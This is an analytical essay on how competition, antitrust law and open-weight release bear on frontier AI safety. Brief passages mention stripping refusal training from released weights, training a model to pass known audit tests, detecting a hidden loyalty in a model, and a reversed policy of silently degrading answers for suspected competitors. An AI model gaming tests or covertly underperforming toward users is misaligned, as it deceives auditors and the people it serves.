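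Suppose a business borrows $100 and can choose between a safe project that returns $115 and a risky one that has a 50 percent chance of returning $120 and otherwise returns nothing. At 5 percent interest, the safe project leaves the business $10 and the risky one an average of $7.50. At 12 percent, the safe project leaves $3 and the risky one an average of $4, because the bank bears most of the loss if the risky project fails.

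*Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* (Martinez-Miera and Repullo, 2010) combined the two arguments. Lower interest rates reduce defaults, but they also reduce the income from good loans that covers losses on bad ones. For example, a bank might have 100 loans of $1,000 and recover nothing from borrowers who default. At 12 percent interest and six defaults, it earns $11,280 in interest and loses $6,000 in principal. At 5 percent and four defaults, it earns $4,800 and loses $4,000, which leaves much less to absorb a bad year.

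Their model can therefore produce a U-shaped risk curve, in which new competitors make banks safer when the market is very concentrated and riskier once it is already competitive. The point of lowest risk depends on the assumptions, so the model doesn't give an ideal number of banks.

Keeley's argument applies fairly well to AI, where fast followers could cut the profits that give the leaders a reason to be careful. Boyd and de Nicoló's argument is harder to apply, because a higher subscription price doesn't obviously lead customers to use a model more dangerously. So the U-shaped curve is weak evidence that a fourth or fifth frontier developer would make AI safer.

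### Inspectors and rating agencies

Competition is most clearly harmful when the customer wants a lenient judgement. In New York State, private garages test cars for excessive pollution, and the state limits the fee. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) analysed 28 million tests from more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors passed a larger share of cars and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed.

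Cars may be cleaner in areas with many garages, which could explain some of the difference in pass rates. But the risk of losing customers gave garages a reason to be lenient. Like hospitals under the English reform, garages had little room to compete on price, so they had to offer something else that customers valued. This was survival for patients but a passing result for drivers, and the people who breathed the extra pollution had no say in the choice of garage.

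Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to default, and the company that issues a bond usually pays for its rating. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the business until a third agency, Fitch, grew. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Becker and Milbourn compared industries where Fitch gained more business with those where it gained less. As Fitch's share rose, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting defaults.

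This evidence is weaker than the evidence on garages. Fitch may have grown fastest in industries whose ratings would have risen anyway. When Bae, Kang and Wang re-examined the question in 2015 and accounted for hidden differences between industries, they found no link between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings.

### Companies that audit AI models

An AI developer that chooses its own auditor is in a similar position to the driver. The Illinois audit law bars pay that depends on the result, but a developer can still replace a strict auditor the following year.

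Suppose an audit contract is worth $10 million a year, and a developer that receives a bad report switches auditors 10 percent of the time if there is one other auditor and half the time if there are five. A bad report then costs the auditor an average of $1 million in next year's business in the first case and $5 million in the second. Concentration among developers adds to the pressure on auditors to avoid bad reports. An auditor with three equal clients loses a third of its revenue when one leaves, while an auditor with nine loses a ninth.

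A market with few developers and many auditors would therefore be the worst combination for honest audits. With only one auditor, developers couldn't shop around, but nobody would catch what that auditor missed. A better solution is for a regulator to assign auditors, set their fees and recheck some of their work. Several auditors could then compete on accuracy. The nuclear industry has a similar protection, because operators can't easily leave INPO for a more lenient inspector.

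Inspectors also learn more if they arrive without warning. Ball described an FDA trial of unannounced inspections in India, in which the odds of the worst result were nearly 250 percent higher than in earlier, announced inspections of the same factories. If 10 percent of announced inspections had ended that way, about 28 percent of unannounced ones would have. Some factories may have deteriorated between visits, but such a large change suggests that managers had been hiding problems. An AI developer that knows the tests in advance could similarly train its model to pass them, so auditors should keep some tests secret.

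### When evidence from other industries applies to AI

How far these findings apply to AI depends on four conditions. One is whether customers can see quality. Buyers of AI can see everyday errors but not rare dangers. English hospitals in the 1990s show the risk, because they improved the parts of care that buyers measured while patients died from problems that buyers had no way to measure.

Who suffers also matters. Patients share their doctors' wish for good care, but many victims of an AI disaster would be outsiders, like the people who breathe a car's exhaust. Regulation can make up for this if officials can stop a dangerous product, as they can with aircraft and reactors. American AI laws so far mostly require developers to publish and report information.

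Finally, accidents have to be common enough for a change in their rate to be noticeable. Suppose a change in the market doubled the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe from 1 to 2 percent. The chance of a decade without one would fall only from 90 to 82 percent, so after ten years without a catastrophe, regulators would have learned almost nothing about whether the change had been a mistake.

| Condition | Airlines, aircraft and nuclear power | Medicines and hospitals | Banks and inspection firms | Frontier AI |
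|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can customers see quality? | Rarely | Partly in hospitals, hardly at all in generic drugs | Rarely in banks; drivers may prefer a lenient test | Everyday errors yes, rare dangers no |
| Who bears the harm? | Passengers, workers and people near reactors | Patients | Deposit insurers, investors and the public | Customers for ordinary faults, largely outsiders for disasters |
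| Is regulation strong? | Yes, though the FAA delegated much of its work to Boeing | Strong on drug approval, weaker on foreign factories | Strong for banks, hard to enforce on garages | New, and mostly limited to reporting |
| Are accidents frequent enough to learn from? | Small incidents yes, crashes and meltdowns rarely | Yes | Lenient tests yes, banking crises rarely | Ordinary faults yes, catastrophes no |

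## What does each view imply for antitrust?

Antitrust law limits what rival developers may agree to do together and gives governments some control over how many developers there are. These are separate issues. Someone who fears both racing and concentrated power might let Anthropic and OpenAI agree on a slowdown but stop them from merging. Someone who thinks competition makes products safer might oppose both the agreement and the merger. Someone who doubts that rivals will keep an agreement might prefer the merger.

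### Why a joint pause may be illegal

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without hearing any justification.

If two developers agree to use the same test for biological dangers, a court would probably apply the rule of reason, and the companies could argue that a shared test helps customers compare their models. If they agree instead that neither will release a new model before June, customers get fewer new models, whatever the companies' motive. Felstead points out that a joint pause has the form of an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products. A court might therefore condemn it without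 asking how dangerous the models are.

A court might not treat an agreement among AI developers to limit output as illegal per se. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court wrote that it ordinarily condemns limits on output per se, but it applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football because a sports league can't exist without some common rules, and the NCAA still lost. AI developers would find it hard to make the same argument, since each can build and sell a model without its rivals' help.

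Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition serves the public, so an industry can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

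Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient with AI because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mainly on outsiders. The scale of the harm is the better reason, because a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, and the Court still rejected the engineers' defence.

### How the design of a pause changes the legal risk

In Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a failed test for dangerous capabilities triggers a pause. Felstead ranks several versions of it by legal risk. A pause that each company decides on alone carries the least legal risk, because Section 1 applies only to agreements. It also achieves the least, since rivals can carry on.

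A formal agreement to pause would bind the companies most firmly, but it is also the most likely to be illegal per se. In an intermediate version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop its rivals' work. Courts have sometimes treated separate contracts with one intermediary as a single agreement between competitors, especially when each company signed because it expected the others to.

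The measures that make an agreement to pause more reliable also make it harder to defend in court. Rivals are more likely to keep an agreement if they can detect and punish anyone who breaks it, but Felstead notes that commitments, notifications, checks and penalties would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

### OpenAI's promise to help a safer rival

OpenAI's charter contains a promise that could lead to such an agreement. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years, and OpenAI would settle the details case by case.

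Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that OpenAI could probably decide alone to stop competing with another project without breaking Section 1 of the Sherman Act. Assisting that project would presumably require its consent, and a court might then treat the arrangement as an agreement between competitors to restrict output.

The clause was still in OpenAI's charter in March 2026, when Felstead analysed it, but it does little to constrain the company. The charter doesn't define a safety-conscious project or give a way to tell when one is close to AGI, so OpenAI could always decide that no rival qualified. In late 2026, OpenAI was still competing with Anthropic, whose models were about as capable as its own.

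If OpenAI kept the promise, there would be one fewer frontier developer when a race would be most dangerous. That would appeal to people who worry mainly about racing. But the project that received OpenAI's help would lose one of its closest rivals just as it was about to gain enormous power.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei published his call for pacing, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, makes a single claim, under Section 1 of the Sherman Act (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). On behalf of all paying customers, the subscribers seek three times their losses and a court order against the alleged agreement.

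The plaintiffs argue that the companies reached their agreement in public, when Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. The complaint also alleges that the companies' representatives had met regularly in a working group since July.

Antitrust plaintiffs usually complain that a price went up, but these subscribers argue that they pay the same price for models that improve more slowly than they would have under competition. If the slowdown made a $20 monthly subscription worth only $18, each customer would lose $2 a month. Ten million customers would lose $240 million a year, and treble damages would be $720 million.

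The complaint has several weaknesses. Courts don't infer an agreement just because rivals behave alike, and endorsing an essay is very different from promising to delay a product. OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed down at different times and for different reasons. According to the complaint itself, the alleged agreement had not yet affected any product on sale. The working group could matter more if its members discussed release dates rather than safety methods.

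The companies had not responded to the complaint by October 3. Their responses were due on October 14 and 15, and the first case conference is scheduled for December 23.

Even a weak antitrust case can discourage cooperation, because a company's lawyers must consider years of litigation, triple damages and further suits by customers and state attorneys general. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argued that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial collaboration.

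According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the subscribers' lawyer, Nick Rowley, objects to letting powerful companies control AI safety through private agreements, but the subscribers don't object to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. Their position on private agreements is close to that of industry critics who also want AI development to slow down.

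### A waiver or a new law

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work.

A waiver from the Department of Justice would give the companies limited protection, because the department can promise not to sue but can't stop customers or states from suing. *Buist* is a private suit, so a waiver would not have prevented it. Only Congress could give the companies full protection.

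Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks had already proposed a broader exemption in July. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies share information about six kinds of danger, including theft by hostile states, help with making weapons, and AI that escapes human oversight. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI, on several conditions:

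- Before a joint delay begins, the companies must tell the Department of Justice in writing which danger they are responding to and what they plan to restrict.
- If someone sues, the companies must prove that they acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of their action had another purpose.
- The Attorney General can still ask a court to stop a delay that is likely to increase the overall danger.

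The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) describes the bill as a "narrowly tailored antitrust safe harbor" that preserves the bans on price-fixing and monopolisation. But the bill's list of practices that remain illegal applies only to information sharing, so for joint delays, customers would have to rely on the test of purpose. The companies would need only to notify the department, not get its approval, and the notices would be secret. The bill sets no limit on how long a delay could last.

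The test of purpose could still be hard to pass. A pause protects whichever company is ahead, and the *Buist* complaint quotes Amodei's essay as arguing that coordination would let companies slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A plaintiff could cite that phrase as evidence of a commercial motive. Amodei might answer that removing the commercial penalty for slowing down makes a safety agreement possible.

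The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee, and PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* records no later step. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had also at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill.

### Does antitrust law really prevent cooperation?

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues for the bill. Its writers work with the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors, so they are not neutral. Their best evidence is testimony from Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He said antitrust concerns had kept its members from discussing how to counter distillation by foreign rivals.

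Stopping distillation may require companies to restrict their models together, because a follower needs access to only one comparable model to copy its abilities. If each of three leaders had an independent 70 percent chance of restricting its newest model, all three would do so only 34 percent of the time. With nine developers, the figure would be 4 percent. An agreement could get all of them to restrict their models, but it would resemble a limit on output. For this purpose, having fewer developers and allowing them to coordinate are partial substitutes.

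Antitrust law may not be the only obstacle to cooperation between AI companies. Just Security concedes that competition and personal rivalries also limit how closely they work together. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models they had already released. Felstead suggests that they may have feared legal scrutiny. An antitrust exemption would remove that reason, but not the companies' commercial reason to hide unreleased products from a competitor.

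*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse". It offers a structure for safety talks until Washington provides real leadership.

Antitrust specialists are also wary of an exemption. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published unsigned answers from experts asked about joint slowdowns. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that harm competition. Another thought AI developers had already shown that their incentives don't lead them to protect the public, and wanted the government to regulate frontier models in advance instead. At least one would accept an exemption.

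One expert thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation. Another doubted that the agencies could weigh safety against lost competition at all, partly because of the *Professional Engineers* decision, and feared that accepting safety as a justification would invite justifications based on many other social and political goals. The answers help explain the legal arguments, but they don't show what most antitrust lawyers think, because the experts are unnamed and a business lobby chose them.

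### Guidance from the agencies

In December 2024, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them. In 2026, they opened a joint inquiry into new guidelines. The FTC asked which topics and technologies need guidance, and gave algorithmic pricing and data sharing as examples. Several groups, including the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies to cover AI safety. The agencies had issued no guidance on AI security when Just Security made its case in the summer.

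Guidance is easier to change than a statute as the technology develops, but like a waiver, it doesn't bind private plaintiffs. A company can also ask the Department of Justice to review a specific plan, but the review often takes months, and a model that is dangerous today may be out of date by then.

Cybersecurity offers a precedent. In April 2014, the agencies said that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyberattacks. Enough doubt remained that Congress passed an antitrust exemption in December 2015, 20 months later. At the recent pace of progress, the top score on Epoch AI's index would rise by about 23 points in 20 months, more than the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5.

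Felstead proposes changing another law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. It requires courts to judge qualifying joint research by the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to actual losses. The Act now excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead would include those that respond to a specific danger, if the process were transparent, time-limited and open to review. Adding these conditions to the Schiff-Banks bill, which has no time limit and keeps notices secret, would make it harder to abuse.

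Congress could also avoid the problem by ordering the slowdown itself, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. If Congress imposed the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei proposed in November, Anthropic and OpenAI could both comply without making an agreement with each other. Felstead considers a legal duty to stop at specified danger thresholds the cleanest solution, but the least likely in the near term. Such a duty would also cover American companies that refused to join a voluntary pause.

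### Policies that change the market's structure

Governments can also influence how many frontier developers there are, who owns them and how they treat their customers. Each policy rests on a different belief about what makes AI safe.

| Policy | Belief about safety that supports it |
|---|---|
| Block mergers between developers | Rivals expose each other's faults and keep power divided |
| Separate developers from cloud owners | Control of both computing and models gives a few companies too much power |
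| Create a public developer | The pursuit of profit is a main cause of carelessness |
| Regulate developers like utilities | A few developers are safer, provided that a regulator controls them |
| Leave the market alone | Competition already rewards safety, or safety rules work whatever the number of companies |

Existing law makes a merger of the leaders difficult. The Clayton Act forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition. In the larger of You and Bye's market estimates, Anthropic has 33 percent of generative AI revenue and OpenAI has 20 percent. Merging them would add 2 × 33 × 20 = 1,320 points to the HHI, and the merged company alone would contribute 2,809. Both figures are far above the levels at which American agencies presume harm. A merger between two followers with 1 percent each would add only 2 points.

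In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, though, a merger of the top two teams is the most likely to give the leader time to be careful. People who consider racing the main danger might therefore want to allow the merger that most clearly conflicts with the guidelines. They would probably need Congress to change the law, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963) that wider social or economic benefits can't justify a merger that substantially lessens competition. As with the engineers, safety is unlikely to count as a defence for merging companies.

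Blocking mergers preserves existing rivals but doesn't create new ones. Narechania and Sitaraman worry that a few companies own most of the cloud computing developers need, and they support separating businesses at different levels of the industry. Google, for example, rents computing to other developers while building its own models, so it could favour its own models or charge rivals more. A separate cloud company would have less reason to favour one developer over another.

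Separation might make entry easier, but it could either improve or reduce safety. Each new developer could be another rival in the race and another source of accidents. A developer split from a large parent would also have less to lose in a disaster. Trout found that Alphabet could easily survive a $20 billion claim, but its AI laboratory might not if it were a separate company. Cloud owners also help fund other developers, so a strict ban on such investments could leave fewer companies at the frontier. In 2025, the Department of Justice dropped a proposal to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic.

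A public developer could offer customers an alternative without forcing any company to close or split. It might publish its safety research and refuse to rush out a model just to win customers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a cautious public project can sometimes make a race safer. But it would also be another target for thieves. Funding is another obstacle, since a single frontier model can cost $1 billion to train and the federal government gave its main testing centre about $15 million.

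Under utility-style regulation, the government would accept that only a few companies may survive, and a regulator could set safety standards for them, require fair access and limit prices. Vipra and Korinek recommend something close to this for the most capable models. They want regulators to enforce quality standards, including safety, because market pressure is weak. They also want antitrust authorities to keep the market open to challengers and prevent a monopoly in models from spreading to the products built on them.

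Price control is the least convincing part of the utility approach. It could let a developer recover the cost of safety work from its customers, which competition might not allow. But the American nuclear reactors that Hausman studied became safer after they left price regulation. Utility regulators can also take most of a year to set a price, by which time a developer may have replaced the model. If followers keep matching the leaders within about six months, there may be little monopoly pricing to control. Safety standards would still be useful, though a regulator overseeing so few companies would be vulnerable to capture.

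Goldstein and Salib's forecast that followers will keep catching up is the main economic argument for leaving the market alone. Airlines offer some evidence that this can be safe, since Rose found no increase in accident risk after they began to compete on fares under the same safety regulator. A government could likewise let the number of AI developers rise or fall and regulate their safety directly. But so far, American AI laws are much weaker than airline safety rules.

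Waiting to enforce antitrust law would be a serious mistake if AI began to speed up its owner's research so much that no follower could catch up. Antitrust cases are slow. The Department of Justice sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the court didn't decide on remedies until September 2025. A similar case against an AI developer might end years after the developer's lead had become decisive.

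## What does each view imply for releasing model weights?

A developer can give up exclusive control of a model in a day by publishing the weights, while an antitrust case can take years. People who fear concentrated power see publishing as a quick remedy, but those who fear misuse object that nobody can take the weights back.

Someone who uses a closed model sends requests to the developer's computers, so the developer can refuse a request, look for suspicious patterns, ban the user, correct a fault or withdraw the model. The developer can do none of this with a copy that someone has downloaded. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds that people with the weights can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

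Release also gives other developers a cheap starting point. Suppose a start-up would need $100 million to train a general model and another $10 million to adapt it to medical work. With free weights, it needs only the $10 million. A criminal group that wants to make a model better at hacking would also save the $100 million.

### Release as a remedy for concentration

In Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026), more than 200 organisations urged Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Of the five best-resourced frontier developers, Google, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX signed it and Anthropic did not. The signatories argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that releasing weights brings competition, lower costs and more people who can find and fix faults. Many of them sell chips, cloud computing or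 applications, so they would profit if models became cheap.

The June export controls illustrate the argument about independence. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled Mythos and Fable worldwide under the controls because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. A business running an open-weight model on its own computers would not have lost access. A supplier also can't change or retire a downloaded model.

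Release also helps outside researchers. AISI says some safety research, including some of its own, requires access to weights. But developers of open-weight models don't have to publish their training data. When Lamerton and Roger looked for a secret loyalty in a model, they found that checking the training data worked much better than questioning the model.

Konwinski argues that medicine and aviation became safer because people outside any one institution could challenge assumptions and find mistakes. He contrasts this with an Anthropic policy from mid-2026 that could silently worsen its model's answers for users who seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company thought the decision was its to make. He still rejects "openness at all costs".

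Asawa and Gonzalez (2026), in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, also want to avoid both dangers, but they doubt that open weights alone can solve the problem of concentration. Few private investors will pay for a frontier model that its developer gives away, and governments are unlikely to let developers release a model as dangerous as Mythos, because nobody knows how to enforce safeguards on published weights. Weaker open models avoid the safety problem but leave the most powerful systems with the same few companies.

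### How much misuse does release add?

The added risk of releasing a model's weights is the harm that keeping them private would have prevented. Suppose 1,000 criminals want a model's help to break into companies, and a closed model's safeguards stop all but 50. If the developer publishes the weights, all 1,000 can get help, 950 more than before. If an equally capable open-weight model is already available, the release adds almost no risk. Most of the added risk therefore comes from the first release at each new level of ability, and one incautious developer is enough to cause it.

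The best data concern hacking. In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. It completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for the best earlier open-weight model and 28.5 for the best American models. The testers also asked models to write attacks for 41 known flaws in software used by the Chrome browser. The most serious result was running code of the attacker's choice, which the best models achieved in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none.

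These scores understate the relative danger of open-weight models, because the testers had switched off the safeguards that the public versions of the American models have. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal may therefore have to choose between a stronger model whose safeguards resist misuse and a weaker one that will attempt the attack.

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result mainly suggests a danger to small, poorly protected organisations. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that no publicly evaluated model could complete any of another set of long attacks at the end of 2025. Closed models began to complete some early in 2026, and Kimi K3 had done so by the summer. None of these tests measures how many real attacks open-weight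 models have caused.

Low prices help attackers as well as honest customers. AISI calculated that hacking tasks both models always solved cost $12.50 each with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 each with the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the same budget would pay for about 45 times as many of these tasks with DeepSeek.

Supporters of release answer that defenders need capable models too. The programmer who blogs as antirez complains that open-source maintainers miss security flaws they could find with the restricted models, while attackers can train open-weight models further.

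In a July statement published by Anthropic, Amodei doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worried that a capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years. The case for giving defenders open models is therefore stronger in cybersecurity than in biology, because a programmer can fix a software flaw and send the patch to millions of computers. AISI tested only hacking and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

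### Does release slow the race?

Releasing model weights can make winning less valuable. A leader has less to gain from a dangerous shortcut if a free model will soon do the same work. In Polborn's example with two developers, halving the value of winning from 0.1 to 0.05 lowers the probability of catastrophe from 42 to 27 percent.

But free weights can bring in developers that couldn't otherwise compete, and some of them may care more about winning than the existing developers do. In Polborn's model, one such newcomer is enough to make a catastrophe more likely, however little the others care about the prize. An open-weight model six months behind the frontier would also do little to reduce the prize if the winner gained a permanent lead by using its AI to speed up AI research.

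A free competitor can even give a leader more reason to hurry. Suppose the leader could release a new model on January 1, and an open-weight model will match it on July 1. Two more months of testing would use up a third of the leader's time without a free competitor. If the open-weight model will arrive on April 1 instead, the same testing would use up two-thirds of that time.

Releasing weights also weakens a pause. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to fix flaws before everyone has similar tools. If the leading developers pause and a follower releases the weights of a comparable model, the pause no longer keeps that ability from the public, and a later agreement can't recall the weights.

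OpenAI signed the industry letter on July 24. Willison notes that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed "Pacing the Frontier", which appeared four days later. Supporting both letters is consistent only if even open-weight developers would wait at some level of ability.

The leaders can slow some followers by making distillation harder. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic stopped letting users edit conversation histories, partly to make its models' reasoning harder to copy. If such measures work, defenders will have more time to prepare and the leaders will have more power.

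### Compulsory tests and the power to block a release

In June, Amodei proposed a power to block or reverse model releases. A government could use it to order a company to switch off a closed model after release, but it would have to block an open-weight model before publication.

In his July statement, Amodei said the tests should cover all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and exempt weaker ones. He opposed banning open-weight models as a category and called those without dangerous abilities "a public good". He worries more that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, whether or not it publishes the weights. He would rather restrict China's access to chips and stop large-scale distillation. Both measures would also protect Anthropic from cheaper competitors, although Amodei says that is not his aim.

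In the Washington Examiner, Eric Miller compared such rules to letting brand-name drug makers design the approval process for generics. The exemption for weaker models would protect most start-ups. But a company that gives away a highly capable model has less revenue to pay for tests than one that sells access, so mandatory testing could discourage release even if every model passed. The government could reduce this problem by paying for the tests.

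An American law would have little effect on weights published abroad. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by July 27. The British and American institutes reported on the model on July 23, but neither could block publication. The US government could forbid American companies to use such a model, but Amodei points out that this ban would probably not reach criminals. He thinks testing would have to be global to work, and that China might agree to it because biological weapons threaten China too.

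### The American position in late 2026

American policy treats open-weight models more leniently than closed ones. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that on August 4 the White House showed companies its plan for voluntary testing before release, and that the plan exempts open models. Xinhua, citing American media, said the plan covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, but that open-weight models could face review later if they improve enough.

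The exemption is reasonable while American open-weight models are well behind the frontier. But it covers models whose release nobody can undo, so testing them only after a breakthrough could be too late.

Chinese models are a separate dispute. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that after Kimi K3 appeared, the administration considered sanctions against Chinese developers accused of distilling American models. By mid-October, it had not put any of them on its trade blacklist over distillation. Zhou describes a narrower American response that combines limits on government purchases, technical barriers to distillation and support for domestic open-weight models. That support has limits. The White House left open-weight AI off its list of 15 technologies critical to national security, according to Stan's *The US critical tech list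 has crypto, not open-weight AI* (2026).

### China's draft export controls

On October 16, China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports. The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code, and require licences for other technology, such as AI tools that help find software flaws. The commerce ministry said it wanted to keep such tools from people who might attack critical infrastructure.

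The draft is lenient towards open source. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) says it exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. New open-source releases of controlled technology would qualify for automatic licences, which the ministry says would come almost as soon as a company applied. Xie and Huang report in *Commerce Ministry Explains Revisions to the Export Catalogue* (2026) that foreigners could also keep using restricted models through websites and apps. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, but the terms would be easier if the Chinese company used its own cloud.

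Even an automatic licence requires an application, so officials learn what a company plans to release and have a chance to refuse. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concluded that Beijing was not stopping the flow of open models but was making clear that it could. Until the final rules take effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by October 22, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

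Beijing had been considering tighter control for months. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. President Xi Jinping encouraged open source in a July speech but also called for security and control. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) concluded that the government had not yet decided how to balance these goals.

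This uncertainty weakens the case for open weights as a remedy for concentration. The strongest open-weight models come from a few Chinese companies, and the Chinese government alone could stop them from releasing more. People who had downloaded Kimi K3 could keep using it, but it would fall further behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's models every month.

### Between secrecy and full release

**Delayed release** gives defenders time. If a new model could find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders with early access fixed 15 percent of the remaining flaws each month, about 380 would remain if the developer published the weights after six months, and about 140 after a year. A delay helps much less against biological weapons if better defences take years. Delaying release also leaves the developer with exclusive control while the model is most valuable.

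**Access for vetted researchers** lets outsiders examine a model's internal workings without giving everyone a copy. Asawa and Gonzalez support secure access of this kind but warn that it isn't impartial if the developer decides who gets in, what they may study and when their access ends. Governments can be poor judges too. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) describes officials taking over decisions about who could use new models, although a White House official denied that the administration approves companies' releases. An independent body with published criteria would be harder for a developer or government to control. Each person with a copy of the weights would still add some risk of theft.

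**Releasing only models below a capability threshold** makes weaker models public and keeps dangerous ones closed. According to Baker McKenzie, China may be moving towards this policy by keeping "good-enough" models open and restricting the best. Tests would have to cover what a model can do after further training, because users could train a published model past the threshold. Someone must also decide whether to raise the threshold as defences improve, because if it stays fixed, public models will fall ever further behind private ones.

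**A public or shared model** could give researchers and businesses an alternative to the leading companies. Konwinski proposes a "research commons" with frontier-scale computing, funded by governments, philanthropists and companies. He expects it to have less money than the largest developers but thinks the tighter budget could lead it to methods they overlook. Asawa and Gonzalez want permanent funding for similar institutions, because today's frontier developers began with public-spirited aims and then took on commercial interests to pay for their research. A shared model need not be open-weight, since its operator could offer it through a monitored service and give the weights only to vetted researchers.

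The table gives a plausible ranking of these options, with 1 as the most preferred.

| Option | Someone who fears misuse | Someone who fears concentrated power |
|---|---|---|
| Access for vetted researchers | 1 | 5 |
| Release below a capability threshold | 2 | 4 |
| Public or shared model, run as a monitored service | 3 | 2 |
| Delayed release of every model | 4 | 3 |
| Immediate release of every model | 5 | 1 |

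People who fear misuse and people who fear concentrated power disagree as much about vetted access as about immediate release. Those who fear misuse like vetted access because few people hold the weights and most users face safeguards, while those who fear concentrated power object that a company or government still chooses who gets access. They disagree in a similar way about withholding weights above a capability threshold, because the abilities too dangerous to publish, such as advanced hacking, are also the ones that could help a small group seize power.

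A shared model does fairly well in both columns because it adds an independent supplier while keeping the ability to monitor users and withdraw the model. But it would do worse in the second column if the government that funded it could decide who may use it.
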